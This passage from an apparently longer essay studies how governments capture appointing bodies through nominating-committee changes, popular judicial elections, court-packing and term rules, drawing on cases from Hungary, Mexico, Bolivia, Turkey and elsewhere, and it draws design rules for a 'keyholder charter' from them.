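Hungary's parliament elects constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority. Until 2010 it could choose only among candidates nominated by a committee with one member from each party in parliament. Fidesz and its ally held two of the five places after the 2010 election, so they would have needed the support of at least one opposition party to nominate a candidate. In July 2010 they amended the constitution to distribute the places according to each party's number of seats in parliament, which gave them a majority on the committee as well. One of the first two judges they chose was István Stumpf, who had run the prime minister's office in Orbán's first government.

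The old rule was flawed. It gave a party with 5% of the seats in parliament as much say on the committee as a party with more than half, and two of the court's 11 seats were empty when parliament changed the rule. But the committee's nomination was the only step that Fidesz could not complete on its own.

A new Media Council, which supervises broadcasters and awards radio frequencies, followed the same year. Parliament elects its members by a two-thirds majority for nine-year terms. The nominating committee must first try to agree unanimously. If it fails, it can nominate candidates with two thirds of its votes, which are weighted by each party's seats in parliament. Fidesz and its ally therefore never needed another party's agreement, and all the members elected in 2010 were their candidates. The chair was Annamária Szalai, a former Fidesz member of parliament.

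The government cited the two-thirds vote and the long terms as guarantees of independence. Nine-year terms would protect a council of mixed origin from the next government, but they also keep a council chosen by one party in place through the next two elections. Fidesz filled the council again in 2019. The council's chair, Mónika Karas, resigned in 2021 with about a year left in her term, so parliament chose her successor for a new nine-year term before the 2022 election instead of after it.

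India kept a seat for the opposition on the committee that selects election commissioners, but made sure that the government could always outvote it. The constitution lets the president appoint commissioners under any law that parliament makes, and for more than 70 years parliament made none, so the prime minister in effect chose them. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ordered that, until parliament acted, a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should advise the president. That December, parliament passed a law that replaced the chief justice on the committee with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister picks.

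The government correctly told critics that the court had described its own arrangement as temporary, and argued that appointing officials is the executive's job. But the prime minister and his own minister can now outvote the opposition leader two to one. The opposition leader cannot block an appointment by staying away, because a vacancy on the committee does not invalidate its decisions. In March 2024, weeks before a general election, the committee filled two of the commission's three seats over the objection of the opposition's member, Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury. He complained that he had received a list of more than 200 names only the night before.

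### What happens when nobody can agree

Venezuela's 1999 constitution requires two thirds of the National Assembly to elect the five members of the National Electoral Council. In 2003 the assembly was almost evenly split, the opposition was pressing for a vote to recall President Chávez, and no list of candidates could win two thirds of the votes. The Supreme Tribunal of Justice declared that the assembly had failed in its duty, and in August the tribunal named all five members itself. Both sides accepted them at first, but the opposition soon considered three of the five to be government supporters.

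The council rejected one petition to recall Chávez and sent back hundreds of thousands of signatures on the next, and the vote did not take place until August 2004. Chávez won. Jorge Rodríguez, one of the council's five members, later became his vice-president. The tribunal filled seats on the council again in 2014, 2016 and 2020.

A country needs an electoral authority, which is a reason to let a court choose the members when the parties can't agree. But negotiators compare every offer with what they will get if the talks fail, so a governing party that expects a friendly court has no reason to accept the opposition's candidates. The two-thirds rule then has little effect, and the side that benefits from the court's choice controls the authority.

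| Body | Ordinary rule | If the vote fails | Who can afford to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's judicial council since 2017 | Three fifths of the Sejm's votes | An absolute majority decides | The governing party |
| Venezuela's electoral council | Two thirds of the assembly | The Supreme Tribunal has stepped in | Whoever controls the tribunal |
| Spain's judicial council | Three fifths of each chamber | The old members stay | Whoever chose the old members |
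| Italy's Constitutional Court, parliament's five seats | At least three fifths of both chambers together | The seats stay empty | Whoever prefers a weaker court |
| Germany's Constitutional Court | Two thirds of the chamber whose turn it is | The other chamber may elect, also by two thirds | Normally nobody |

If the rules never let parliament choose members by a lower majority, appointments can stall for years, as they did in Spain. The judicial council's term ended in December 2018, when the left was in government, but parliament had chosen its members when the conservative People's Party was in power. The two main parties did not agree on new members until June 2024. In 2021 the government's majority barred the expired council from making senior appointments, to put pressure on the conservatives, and vacancies in the Supreme Court piled up. In Italy, four seats on the Constitutional Court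 were empty by the end of 2024. That left 11 judges, the minimum the court needs to sit, until parliament filled the seats in February 2025.

Germany adopted its fallback in December 2024 after studying Poland and Hungary. The fallback still requires agreement, because the second chamber must also reach a two-thirds majority. However, the two-thirds requirement is still in an ordinary statute, so a simple majority could repeal it.

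Large parties may divide the seats between them even where none can reach a supermajority alone. Splitting the appointments among several institutions limits how many seats a party can gain by winning one election. In Italy, parliament, the president and the senior judges each choose five of the 15 constitutional judges, so a party that sweeps parliament can fill at most a third of the court. This protection weakens if the same party also wins the presidency or gains control of the body that chooses the remaining members.

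Election by peers keeps politicians out. It can also produce the closed guild that Law and Justice complained of, and it stops protecting against political control once a captured council has appointed enough of the voters. When Polish judges voted informally in 2026, before parliament elected a new council, they still preferred candidates from associations that had resisted the government. They might not have done so after another decade of appointments by the old council.

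### The rule for a keyholder charter

A keyholder charter should divide appointments among several bodies that no party can win control of in a single election, and it should protect the nominators as firmly as it protects the keyholders. Each body should fill only the seats that fall vacant during its own term, and no official should be able to block an appointment by withholding an oath or a signature. If a body misses its deadline, the charter should fill the seat by lot from a list of qualified candidates, so that neither side has a reason to hold out. The nominators must complete this list before any vacancy arises. The charter should not respond to a missed deadline by lowering the required majority or passing the choice to an institution that one side may control.

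## Electing judges by popular vote in Mexico and Bolivia

Electing judges by popular vote gives the choice to an electorate that no government can replace, rather than to a nominating committee it can capture, but politicians can still influence who is on the ballot. Bolivia has elected the members of its highest courts since 2011. Mexico decided in 2024 to elect every judge in the country, beginning in 2025 with the Supreme Court and half of the lower federal judges. In both countries, politicians helped draw up the lists of candidates, and most voters knew little about the people on them.

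### Mexico's 2024 reform

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had nominated several of the Supreme Court's members, but in 2023 and early 2024 the court kept striking down his measures. In February 2024 he proposed a constitutional amendment under which voters would elect all judges. OEA (2025), the report of the Organization of American States' observer mission, traces the reform to his conflict with the court. The amendment needed two thirds of each chamber of Congress, which his party, Morena, and its allies did not have.

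The June 2024 election changed that. Claudia Sheinbaum, Morena's candidate to succeed him, campaigned on the plan and won easily. Her coalition won nearly three quarters of the seats in the lower house with a little over half of the vote. The constitution stops a party's share of seats from exceeding its share of the vote by more than eight points, but the electoral authorities applied the limit to each party rather than to the coalition, as they had before. In the Senate, two opposition members switched sides and a third voted for the amendment. The new Congress met on 1 September, and by 12 September both chambers and most state legislatures had approved the amendment.

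The reform cut the Supreme Court from 11 members to nine and their terms from 15 years to 12. All nine seats came up for election at once, which mattered more than the smaller size. Lower federal judges had entered through competitive exams and could stay until retirement. The reform gave them nine-year terms instead and let them run for reelection. Tirant's *Dosier Reforma Judicial* (2024) notes that the reform also cut the professional experience required of a Supreme Court judge from ten years to five, and that a district judge now needs none.

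A new Judicial Discipline Tribunal replaced the Federal Judicial Council as the supervisor of judges. Voters across the country elect its five members. It can dismiss any federal judge except those of the Supreme Court and the electoral tribunal, and it assesses newly elected judges after their first year. So a party that wins these five seats gains influence over hundreds of judges, including those whose local elections it lost.

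Supporters told the OEA observers that the old courts were corrupt and secretive and that judges gave jobs to relatives. They said elections would bring judges closer to citizens and let citizens hold them to account. Most people the observers met, including opponents, agreed that the judiciary needed reform. Unlike Fidesz with Hungary's new constitution, supporters could also say that voters had approved the plan, because it was in Sheinbaum's programme.

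### How candidates reached the ballot

The president, Congress and the judiciary each appointed a committee of five lawyers to screen applicants. Nobody set common standards, so each committee wrote its own.

| Committee | Planned test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| President's | A check of the legal requirements and an interview, sometimes shorter than ten minutes | The committee finished its work |
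| Congress's | The same, plus a short essay | The committee finished its work |
| Judiciary's | A written exam in the relevant field of law | The committee stopped before assessing candidates' suitability |

Several candidates admitted to the observers that they had applied to the first two committees because it was easier. In January 2025 a district judge in Michoacán ordered all three committees to stop. The judiciary's committee obeyed. The two political committees continued, arguing that she had no authority over elections. The electoral tribunal then gave the judiciary's list to the Senate's committee, which drew names by lot from everyone who met the formal requirements. The Supreme Court refused to approve the result, so the Senate itself sent it to the electoral institute.

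Morena and its allies held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so they had appointed two of the three committees, and one of those two finished the third committee's list. Sitting judges could run without going through a committee, so some candidates did not owe their place on the ballot to the government. But none of the new candidates had passed a thorough law exam. All three lists involved a lottery, but it did not change who had chosen the names entered in it.

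### The vote of 1 June 2025

Voters had 881 federal posts to fill, and *Las elecciones judiciales federales*, a chapter in a book from Mexico's national university, counts 3,422 candidacies. Each voter received six federal ballots, and in two states local judicial elections brought the total to 13. Voters had to copy candidates' numbers into boxes instead of ticking names. The ballot showed which branch of government had nominated each candidate.

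Candidates could not buy advertising or accept donations, and they received no public money. A candidate for the Supreme Court could spend up to about 1.5 million pesos on a national campaign, roughly 1/450 of the limit for a presidential candidate in 2024. These rules kept rich donors out, but few candidates could make themselves known under them. This gave an advantage to anyone with an organisation that could tell voters which candidates' numbers to write on the ballot.

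Printed and online voting guides, which Mexicans called *acordeones* (slang for crib sheets), did this. The press accused parties and local governments of handing them out, although parties had no legal role in the election. Mexico News Daily's *Fewer than 1 in 7 Mexicans voted in first-ever judicial elections* cites a New York Times report that Morena operatives distributed some of them.

Turnout was about 13 percent, compared with 60.9 percent in the 2024 general election. CANACINTRA (2025), an industry association that sent observers, reported that 10.8 percent of votes were null and that voters left another 12 percent of the boxes empty. Turnout was low partly because Congress gave the electoral institute less than half the money it had asked for, and the institute opened about half the usual number of polling stations. Some opponents also called for a boycott, which made an organised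 minority more powerful. Hugo Aguilar came first in the Supreme Court race with only about six million votes, in a country with roughly 100 million registered voters.

All nine winners of Supreme Court seats had appeared on guides. According to *Noveno Reporte Judicial* (2025), the guides it calls "official" listed 16 people for the three national bodies (the Supreme Court, the discipline tribunal and the upper chamber of the electoral tribunal), and all 16 won. These guides also listed the winners for every regional chamber of the electoral tribunal except one.

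This does not prove that the guides decided the result, because many versions circulated and an analyst can always pick out the most successful one afterwards. Three of the nine were sitting Supreme Court judges, whom voters might have recognised. But name recognition can't explain the regional results, since hardly anyone knew those candidates. Morena also wasn't alone in getting people to the polls. The same report found the highest turnout, 24.3 percent, in Coahuila, which the opposition party PRI governs, while turnout in states under Morena ranged from 9 to 19.5 percent.

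### What the electoral authorities decided

The National Electoral Institute (INE) received complaints about the guides before the vote and passed them to prosecutors. In June it added up the national vote and assigned the nine seats (INE 2025). Its council declared the Supreme Court election valid by six votes to five.

The challenges then went to the upper chamber of the federal electoral tribunal (TEPJF). In August its magistrates voted three to two against annulling the Supreme Court election over the guides. The majority did not consider it proven who had organised the guides or how far they had changed the result. In a related judgment, *SUP-JIN-307/2025 y acumulados* (2025), the tribunal dismissed some claims because the claimants lacked a sufficient legal interest. In practice only candidates could challenge the election, so voters and civic groups could not present the court with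 the evidence they had collected. The Mexican Bar warned that the ruling would encourage more guides, according to a press digest from IECM, Mexico City's electoral institute.

It is hard to prove that a secret campaign changed the result of an election, and courts are right to be reluctant to cancel elections. But these magistrates were unlikely to reassure the public. The reform that created the election had also extended their own terms to 2027, and the Senate had left two of the chamber's seven seats empty since 2023.

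### The new court and the supporters' case

Six of the nine judges who took office in September 2025 had come through the president's screening committee. The other three were the sitting judges, whom López Obrador had chosen. The OAS observers said this raised reasonable doubts about the court's independence from the executive. The court needs six votes to strike down a law for everyone, so a government needs only four reliable judges to prevent that.

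In November 2025, in one of its best-known decisions, the new court rejected appeals by companies belonging to Ricardo Salinas Pliego, a billionaire and prominent critic of the government, against tax bills worth tens of billions of pesos. The ruling pleased the government, but it is weak evidence of whether the judges are independent, because lower courts had already sided with the tax authority. Their votes on laws that matter to the president are a better test, though they can no longer review the content of constitutional amendments.

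Sheinbaum called the election a complete success, stressing that around 13 million people had voted and that professional committees had chosen the candidates (quoted in Cámara de Diputados, 2025). The election did open the judiciary to outsiders. Even some candidates who disliked the reform told the observers that they would otherwise have had little chance of becoming judges. Aguilar, a Mixtec lawyer, became one of the few Indigenous people to lead the court.

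The evidence is weaker on nepotism and corruption. Elections make it harder for a judge to pass a job to a relative, but political families can benefit instead. Lenia Batres, who came second in the Supreme Court race, is the sister of a senior Morena politician. The leaders of both chambers of Congress asked the electoral institute to cancel 26 candidacies over alleged links to organised crime, although the screening committees had approved them. The institute replied that it had no power to do so before the vote. Elections were also meant to bring judges closer to citizens, but about seven in eight registered voters did not vote.

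### The second round moves to 2028

Mexico was due to elect the other half of the lower federal judges in June 2027, on the same day as it elected a new lower house. The OEA observers had warned that parties would find it easy to influence a judicial election held alongside their own. In May 2026 Congress postponed the judicial election. The final text, Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (2026), sets it for the first Sunday of June 2028.

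Some of the changes address complaints about the first round. The heads of the three screening committees will form a commission that sets common criteria and knowledge tests. Each committee will pick its four best candidates for a post, then draw two of them by lot. Voters will mark one name per legal field instead of copying out numbers, and polling stations will count the votes themselves. The ballot will still show who nominated each candidate, which the observers had advised against.

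The three branches of government also still control the lists of candidates. The judiciary's candidates now need approval from six members of the Supreme Court that voters elected in 2025. If that court is loyal to the government, the government and its allies control all three lists, and the first election influences who is nominated in the second. Poland's captured judicial council similarly gained influence over its own membership.

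The new date coincides with a possible vote on whether to recall the president. Blanco (2026), in *Aprueban reforma judicial de Sheinbaum en México*, quotes the legal scholar Javier Contreras, who calls the changes cosmetic and expects Sheinbaum's popularity to help candidates linked to her party. Contreras also objects that the new rules don't require the national judicial training school to certify candidates.

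A late addition cut the terms of lower federal judges elected in 2028 from nine years to eight. Another lets current magistrates of the electoral tribunal's upper chamber stay until 2028 and then run for another term, which would keep some of them there for almost 17 years, according to W Radio's *Diputados aprueban aplazar elección judicial al 2028* (2026). Several Morena deputies abstained, and one spoke against the re-election clause. The magistrates who will hear most of the challenges to the 2028 election therefore owe two extensions to the majority whose conduct they may have to judge. States are moving their own judicial elections to the same day. Mexico City's congress voted to do so on 1 October 2026 by 46 votes to 17, according to Vanguardia's *Congreso de CDMX aprueba aplazar elección judicial hasta 2028* (2026).

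### Bolivia: a protest vote without effect

Bolivia has elected its senior judges for longer than Mexico has. Congress used to appoint them, and the parties shared out the seats. Under the 2009 constitution, which President Evo Morales championed, voters elect the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, the Plurinational Constitutional Tribunal, a court for land and environmental disputes, and the judicial council. Members serve six years and cannot be immediately re-elected. But the legislature first selects the candidates, by two thirds of the members present, and the candidates may not campaign.

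The two-thirds rule should have forced the parties to agree on a list. But before the first two elections, Morales's party, the Movement for Socialism (MAS), held two thirds of the seats by itself. The opposition said that every name on the ballot suited the government and urged people to spoil their votes. In the 2011 vote for the Constitutional Tribunal, about 44 percent of ballots were null and 14 percent blank. In 2017 about half were null and another 14 or 15 percent blank, so only about a third of voters backed any candidate.

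The winners took office anyway, because only valid votes counted and the law set no minimum. Voting is compulsory in Bolivia, and turnout was around 80 percent both times, which made it harder for a small organised group to decide the result, as one could in Mexico. But MAS did not need to decide which candidates won, because it controlled the list and had approved all of them.

The 2011 election brought many more women and Indigenous people onto the highest courts, a real gain that supporters could point to. Not every judge did as MAS wished. In 2014, three members of the Constitutional Tribunal provisionally suspended a government law, and the legislature then suspended all three. One of them was Gualberto Cusi, an Aymara lawyer who had won the most votes for the tribunal.

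In November 2017, days before the second judicial election, the elected tribunal allowed Morales to run for a fourth term. The ruling set aside the constitution's limit of two consecutive terms, which voters had refused to change in a referendum the year before. The judges reasoned that the limit violated his human rights, a view the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected in 2021.

### Judges who extended their own terms

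MAS lost its two-thirds majority in 2020 and later split between followers of Morales and of his successor, Luis Arce. No faction could now write the list alone, which was the purpose of the two-thirds rule. But the factions could not agree on a list before the judges' terms ended in early January 2024, and rulings on legal challenges repeatedly interrupted the selection.

In December 2023 Bolivia's Constitutional Tribunal extended the terms of the country's top judges, including its own members, until voters elected successors. It argued that the country could not do without its highest courts. That argument is reasonable for a short gap, and members of Spain's judicial council also stayed on after their terms expired. But in Bolivia the judges who gained from the delay ruled on the disputes that prolonged it.

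Bolivians finally voted on 15 December 2024. Most cast valid ballots this time, which fits the idea that earlier voters had been protesting against a one-party list. But shortly before the vote, the Constitutional Tribunal had stopped parts of it because of complaints about how candidates were selected, so voters filled only seven of nine seats on the Supreme Tribunal and four of nine on the Constitutional Tribunal. Five judges who had extended their own terms kept their seats and held a majority on the Constitutional Tribunal.

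### The rule for a keyholder charter

If a charter has the public elect keyholders, a body independent of governments and AI companies should test the candidates and publish the results before voting starts. Voters should be able to reject the whole list, and the charter should require a minimum share of valid votes for anyone to take a seat. It should also fix the voting date and end every term on schedule. If the vote fails or comes late, a lottery among people who have already passed the test should fill the seat. Keyholders should have no say in when their successors take over.

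## Adding seats to outvote the incumbents

A government that cannot force out an institution's sitting members can still outnumber them by adding seats and filling them with its own people. Security of tenure doesn't prevent this, because the old members keep their posts. András Baka could sue Hungary because he had lost the presidency of his court, but a judge who is only outvoted has lost nothing that another court could restore.

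This is usually called court-packing. Aydin-Cakir defines the term more broadly, to include changes in a court's composition or appointment rules, and describes the practice as one of the methods governments use most often to weaken higher courts.

### How many seats it takes

Suppose a court has N members, f of whom reliably side with the government. If the government adds m seats and fills them all with loyal judges, it has f + m of the N + m votes. For a simple majority, f + m must be more than half of N + m, so m must be more than N − 2f. If a decision requires a share q of the votes, f + m must be at least q(N + m), so m must be at least (qN − f)/(1 − q).

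If two of an institution's nine members are loyal to the government, the government must add six more loyal members for a majority (8 of 15) and 12 for two thirds (14 of 21). A supermajority rule therefore makes it harder for the government to push a decision through. But a government usually wants a constitutional court to leave its laws alone, and a supermajority rule makes it easier to block rulings against them. If the court needs two thirds to strike down a law, adding two loyal judges is enough to prevent it. The government then has four of 11 judges, and the other seven are one short of the eight they need.

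The formula assumes that no incumbent resigns, that the new members stay loyal and that the whole court decides every case. In several of the cases below, at least one of these assumptions failed.

| Body | Seats | Who filled the new seats | Where the size was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, 1937 (failed) | 9 to as many as 15 | The president, with the Senate's consent | Statute |
| Argentina's Supreme Court, 1990 | 5 to 9 | The president, with the Senate's consent | Statute |
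| Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal, 2004 | 20 to 32 | The governing majority in the assembly | Statute |
| Turkey's Constitutional Court, 2010 | 11 to 17 | Four substitute judges moved up; parliament elected two | Constitution |
| Turkey's judicial council, 2010 | 7 to 22 | Mostly judges and prosecutors, by election | Constitution |
| Hungary's Constitutional Court, 2011 | 11 to 15 | The governing two-thirds majority | Constitution |

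### Argentina and Venezuela

When Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in 1989, his predecessor had appointed all five members of the Supreme Court. The government argued that a larger court would work faster, and in April 1990 Congress added four seats. Four appointees would still have been a minority on the nine-member court, but two incumbents resigned, so Menem filled six seats. Argentines came to call his appointees the "automatic majority". In December 1990 the court upheld an emergency decree that had converted savers' bank deposits into government bonds.

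In 2004, Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal was about evenly divided between supporters and opponents of Hugo Chávez. Two years earlier it had voted 11 to 8 against trying four officers over the coup that briefly removed him. In May 2004 his coalition passed a law that raised the number of judges from 20 to 32. All 20 incumbents had won at least two thirds of the assembly's votes, but under the new law a candidate who failed to reach two thirds in three votes needed only a simple majority in the fourth. Human Rights Watch's *Venezuela* (2004) reported that the coalition named the 12 new judges that December.

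The law added two judges to each of the tribunal's six chambers, which decide most of its cases. One extra judge would have tipped the full court of 20, which was evenly divided, but five of the chambers had only three members. By the formula, a government with one supporter in a chamber of three needs exactly two new seats for a majority.

The law's supporters said the judges had too much work. Four sitting judges and a former one told Human Rights Watch that only two or three of the chambers had trouble keeping up, which would not justify enlarging all six. In March 2005 the tribunal's constitutional chamber annulled the ruling that had spared the four officers. In 2022 the assembly cut the tribunal back to 20 seats and appointed its members afresh, so a majority that can add seats can also remove them when it no longer needs them.

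### Hungary's court and central bank

The negotiators of 1989 had made Hungary's Constitutional Court an exceptionally powerful check on the government, as Halmai (2018) explains in *Dismantling Constitutional Review in Hungary*. In 2011 Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to raise the number of judges from 11 to 15. There was a reasonable case for the increase, because the court was originally meant to have 15 members and from 2012 would also hear complaints against the judgments of ordinary courts.

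Fidesz chose two of the 11 judges in 2010. Five more of its choices took office in September 2011, four in the new seats and one in a vacancy. Fidesz had then chosen seven of 15, one short of a majority. Without the new seats, it would have chosen three of 11.

The court could still rule against the government. In December 2012 the Constitutional Court of Hungary (2012) annulled much of the law on the transition to the new constitution. Five judges dissented, four of whom had joined in 2011. István Stumpf, who had once run Orbán's office, sided with the majority. The government gained a majority on the court in 2013 as older judges retired. According to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary's Government Has Taken Control of the Constitutional Court*, by the end of 2014 it had chosen 11 of the 15 judges without negotiating with the opposition.

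The union and two other rights groups compared 23 high-profile cases. The government lost all ten that the court decided before government appointees formed a majority, and won ten of the 13 decided afterwards. The groups were critics of the government and chose which cases to count, and the later cases concerned different laws. Even so, the change is too large for the choice of cases alone to explain.

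Hungary also tried to add posts at its central bank. A Socialist prime minister had nominated the governor, András Simor, whose term ran until March 2013. A law of December 2011 allowed a third deputy governor and raised the maximum size of the Monetary Council, which sets interest rates, from seven to nine. It also let the prime minister, instead of Simor, choose the candidates for deputy governor. The European Central Bank objected, and Hungary was seeking a loan from the EU and the International Monetary Fund. In 2012 the government agreed not to fill the third deputy's post while Simor was in office.

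By then Fidesz hardly needed the post, because it had already changed how the council's four outside members were chosen, and its majority in parliament had elected all four in 2011. In August 2012 the four outvoted Simor and his two deputies and cut interest rates. Hungary was in recession, so the cut was defensible, but the governor no longer controlled the decision. In Turkey, President Erdoğan acted more directly, by dismissing central bank governors.

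### Turkey's Constitutional Court

Turkey's 2010 reform is harder to judge, because the institutions it changed had acted politically themselves. The Justice and Development Party (AKP), Erdoğan's religious conservative party, had governed since 2002. In 2007 the Constitutional Court, which saw itself as the guardian of the secular state, cancelled a parliamentary vote for president that the AKP's candidate was about to win. In 2008 it struck down an amendment that let students wear headscarves at universities. Six of its 11 judges also voted that year to dissolve the AKP, one fewer than the rules required. According to research summarised by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the party used such rulings to justify packing the court.

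In September 2010 Turkish voters approved a package of constitutional amendments that enlarged the Constitutional Court and the judicial council. According to MERIP's *Unpacking Turkey's Court-Packing Referendum* (2010), opponents called it court-packing and complained that voters could not decide on each measure separately. But the package also let citizens bring their own complaints to the court, and it had European support.

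*The Impact of the Compositional Change on the Decisions* (Şener, 2018) describes how the court's new seats were filled. Four substitute judges became full members, and parliament elected the other two, so the AKP's majority in parliament directly chose only two of the 17 members. The president still appointed the rest, and he was now Abdullah Gül, whose election the court had obstructed in 2007.

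Studies differ on how soon the court's decisions changed. In *An Empirical Analysis of Judicial Transformation in Turkey*, Varol, Dalla Pellegrina and Garoupa (2017) examined 200 cases from 2007 to 2014 and found that the court had become more conservative but that there was no statistically significant change in how cases ended. Şener looked at individual votes in challenges to legislation up to 2016 and found that judges were significantly less likely to vote against a law after 2010. These findings are compatible because several judges can change how they vote before the majority does, and Şener's data run two years longer.

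Garoupa and Spruk (2024) measured judicial independence as a whole in *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence*. They compared Turkey with a "synthetic" Turkey, a weighted mixture of other Mediterranean countries that resembled the real one before 2010. After 2010, judicial independence in Turkey fell far below that of its synthetic counterpart, and the 2017 referendum made no significant further difference. But this method cannot separate the effect of enlarging the court from that of enlarging the council, or either of them from the effect of the purges of judges that followed.

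### Turkey's judicial council

Until 2010 Turkey's judicial council had seven members. The justice minister chaired it, his undersecretary had a seat, and the other five members came from the country's highest ordinary court and its highest administrative court. The council chose most of the judges of those two courts, so a small group could renew itself indefinitely. A reform that year expanded the council to 22 members. Judges and prosecutors in the lower courts elected ten, the two high courts elected five, the Justice Academy elected one, and the president appointed four. The high courts' share of the seats fell from five sevenths to less than a quarter.

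The declared aims were a more pluralistic council and faster work, according to the Union of Turkish Bar Associations. The Venice Commission judged in December 2010 that, formally, the new council was much more independent than the old one and met most European standards. In practice, the result depended on who could organise the voters.

Parliament had planned to give each judge one vote, which would have helped candidates backed by a minority of judges win some seats. In July 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down that rule. Parliament then gave each judge as many votes as there were seats, which lets a group with just over half the voters win every seat. Critics said the justice ministry had influenced the first election, and the winners appeared to be government favourites. The government later said that followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen had gained control of the judiciary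 through the same council. Both accounts may be true, since his movement was then the government's ally.

The alliance broke down. In December 2013 prosecutors opened corruption investigations that reached four ministers, and the government called this an attempted coup by Gülen's followers. *Peer Review Mission on the High Council of Judges and Prosecutors* (Giegerich, 2014), a German law professor's assessment for the European Commission, describes how the government responded. In January 2014 a new justice minister persuaded the council to swap two members of the chamber that handles transfers for others on the council. The next day the chamber voted six to one to move prosecutors it held responsible for the investigations. The government did not need to add anyone to the council, because changing who sat in one chamber was enough.

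A law in February gave the minister more control over the council and dismissed its entire staff. The elected members kept their seats, but 80 of the 137 inspectors who investigated judges lost their posts there, as did 29 of the 47 judges who prepared the council's decisions. Officials told Giegerich that the council had filled the high courts with members of "foreign circles", and that a minister who answers to parliament for the council needs power over it. Giegerich replied that the state could have brought disciplinary cases against members who had broken the law, but had brought none.

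In April the enlarged Constitutional Court struck down most of the law, which is evidence that the government did not yet control it. But the court's rulings are not retroactive, so the dismissals stood. In October 2014 lower-court judges and prosecutors voted to fill ten seats, and a list that the authorities reportedly supported won eight of them. The ministry denied interfering. Parliament had kept the voting rule that favours a single well-organised group.

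In 2017, after the failed military coup of 2016, a constitutional amendment reversed the enlargement, cutting the council to 13 members and ending elections by judges. The president, who can now lead a party, appoints four members, and the minister and undersecretary are automatically members. Parliament elects the other seven. The amendment required a new council within 30 days, which also removed the incumbents.

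The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Composition of the Council of Judges and Prosecutors* (2024) recalls the commission's 2017 warning that the amendment's supporters had enough votes in parliament to fill all the council's elected seats. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's top judicial board is under 'complete' executive control*, the commission now says that the appointment rules give the executive "complete control". Turkish officials called some of the commission's sources biased and said that only dismissing disloyal judges could have restored the rule of law.

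### Why Roosevelt's plan failed

In the United States, Congress sets the size of the Supreme Court by ordinary legislation, and changed it several times before settling on nine judges in 1869. The court had been striking down President Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme, and in February 1937 he proposed adding a judge for every one over 70 who did not retire, up to six. Three of the nine usually voted to uphold his laws, so four new judges would have given him a majority.

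Roosevelt's party held more than three quarters of the Senate, and no rule prevented him from adding seats. But his official reason was that elderly judges could not keep up with their work, and the chief justice answered with a letter showing that the court had no backlog. In the spring the court upheld a minimum-wage law and Roosevelt's main labour law, and in May one of the justices most firmly opposed to him announced that he would retire. Many Democrats no longer saw a need for the bill. In June the Senate's judiciary committee, which had a Democratic majority, called it "a dangerous precedent for the future", as Mariner quotes in *Court-Packing in Venezuela*. The bill's chief sponsor in the Senate died in July, and eight days later the Senate sent the bill back to committee.

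The plan failed because senators of the president's own party refused to support it. He was already getting much of what he wanted, and by the middle of 1941 he had appointed seven of the nine judges through ordinary vacancies. The custom of nine judges has lasted, but it depends on similar restraint. In *Good Court-Packing*, Daly describes how the debate revived after the Senate hurriedly confirmed Amy Coney Barrett in October 2020. A 2021 bill would have added four seats to a court with three Democratic appointees, exactly enough for a majority of Democratic appointees, but Democratic leaders did not bring it to a vote.

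### Where to write down the number

An institution's size is least secure when it is set by statute, since whoever wins a parliamentary majority can change the statute. Argentina and Venezuela both enlarged their courts this way. Writing the number into the constitution did not protect Hungary's court, because one party could amend the constitution alone. Turkey's government lacked two thirds of parliament, so it had to hold a referendum, but it could put the new seats and popular reforms to the same vote. In December 2024, Germany moved the size of its Constitutional Court, 16 judges, from statute into the constitution. Changing it now takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which no party has come close to holding. The drawback is that a court with a fixed size cannot easily add judges when its workload grows, although it can hire more staff.

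### The rule for a keyholder charter

A keyholder charter should state the number of keyholders and allow that number to change only under the full amendment rule, in a vote on that question alone. New seats should go to the existing appointing bodies in the same proportions as before. They should open one at a time, starting only after everyone who voted for the change has faced reselection. A reduction should take effect only as terms end. If keyholders work in panels, a lottery should decide who sits on each one. The charter should reset the number of signatures required whenever the number of seats changes, because a fixed number becomes easier to collect as keyholders are added.

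## Long, fixed and staggered terms

Even a government that adds no seats and dismisses nobody gets to appoint new members as terms run out. Staggered terms, which end in different years, slow this down because no government fills all the seats at once. Terms on Slovakia's Constitutional Court were long not staggered, and in February 2019 nine of its 13 judges finished their 12-year terms on the same day. Slovakia introduced staggering in 2021, according to the blog slovakconlaw.

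US Supreme Court justices have no term limits. Outside the Beltway's *Comparative Judiciaries* argues for giving them fixed, staggered terms without reappointment. Several presidents would then shape the court without any one of them dominating it, and each vacancy would matter less.

### How much time staggering buys

If an institution has N seats and its members serve terms of T years that end at regular intervals, N/T seats fall vacant each year. A government that needs m members for a majority and already has f loyal ones must wait (m − f) × T/N years. For a court of 15 judges, where a majority is eight, this gives:

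| | Nine-year terms | Twelve-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies per year | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Years to a majority, starting with no loyal members | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Years to a majority, starting with three | 3 | 4 |
| Seats filled in a four-year parliament | 6 or 7 | 5 |

The figures for three loyal members assume that none of the three is among the next to leave.

Replacing a majority takes just over half a term whether a court has nine members or 15, because a majority is just over half the seats. Where elections come every four years, terms of a little over eight years force a party that starts with no appointees to win twice in a row, so nine-year terms are long enough. Twelve-year terms delay the majority by another 1.6 years, but the party still needs only two wins. A court of 15 would need terms of more than 15 years to make the party win three times.

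### Hungary and Poland against the formula

Hungary's Constitutional Court had 11 seats and nine-year terms when Fidesz took office in May 2010. The formula gives 4.9 years to gain a majority of six, but Fidesz took less than three. *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2015) dates the majority to April 2013, when judges chosen by Fidesz alone came to hold eight of what were by then 15 seats. In Poland, Law and Justice took office in November 2015. The formula gives 4.8 years to gain a majority of eight on the 15-member Constitutional Tribunal, but the party had elected eight judges within 15 months, by the end of February 2017.

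Both governments would have waited much longer if they had only filled seats as they fell vacant:

| | Actual majority | Main shortcut | Majority without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | April 2013 | Four added seats | Autumn 2014 |
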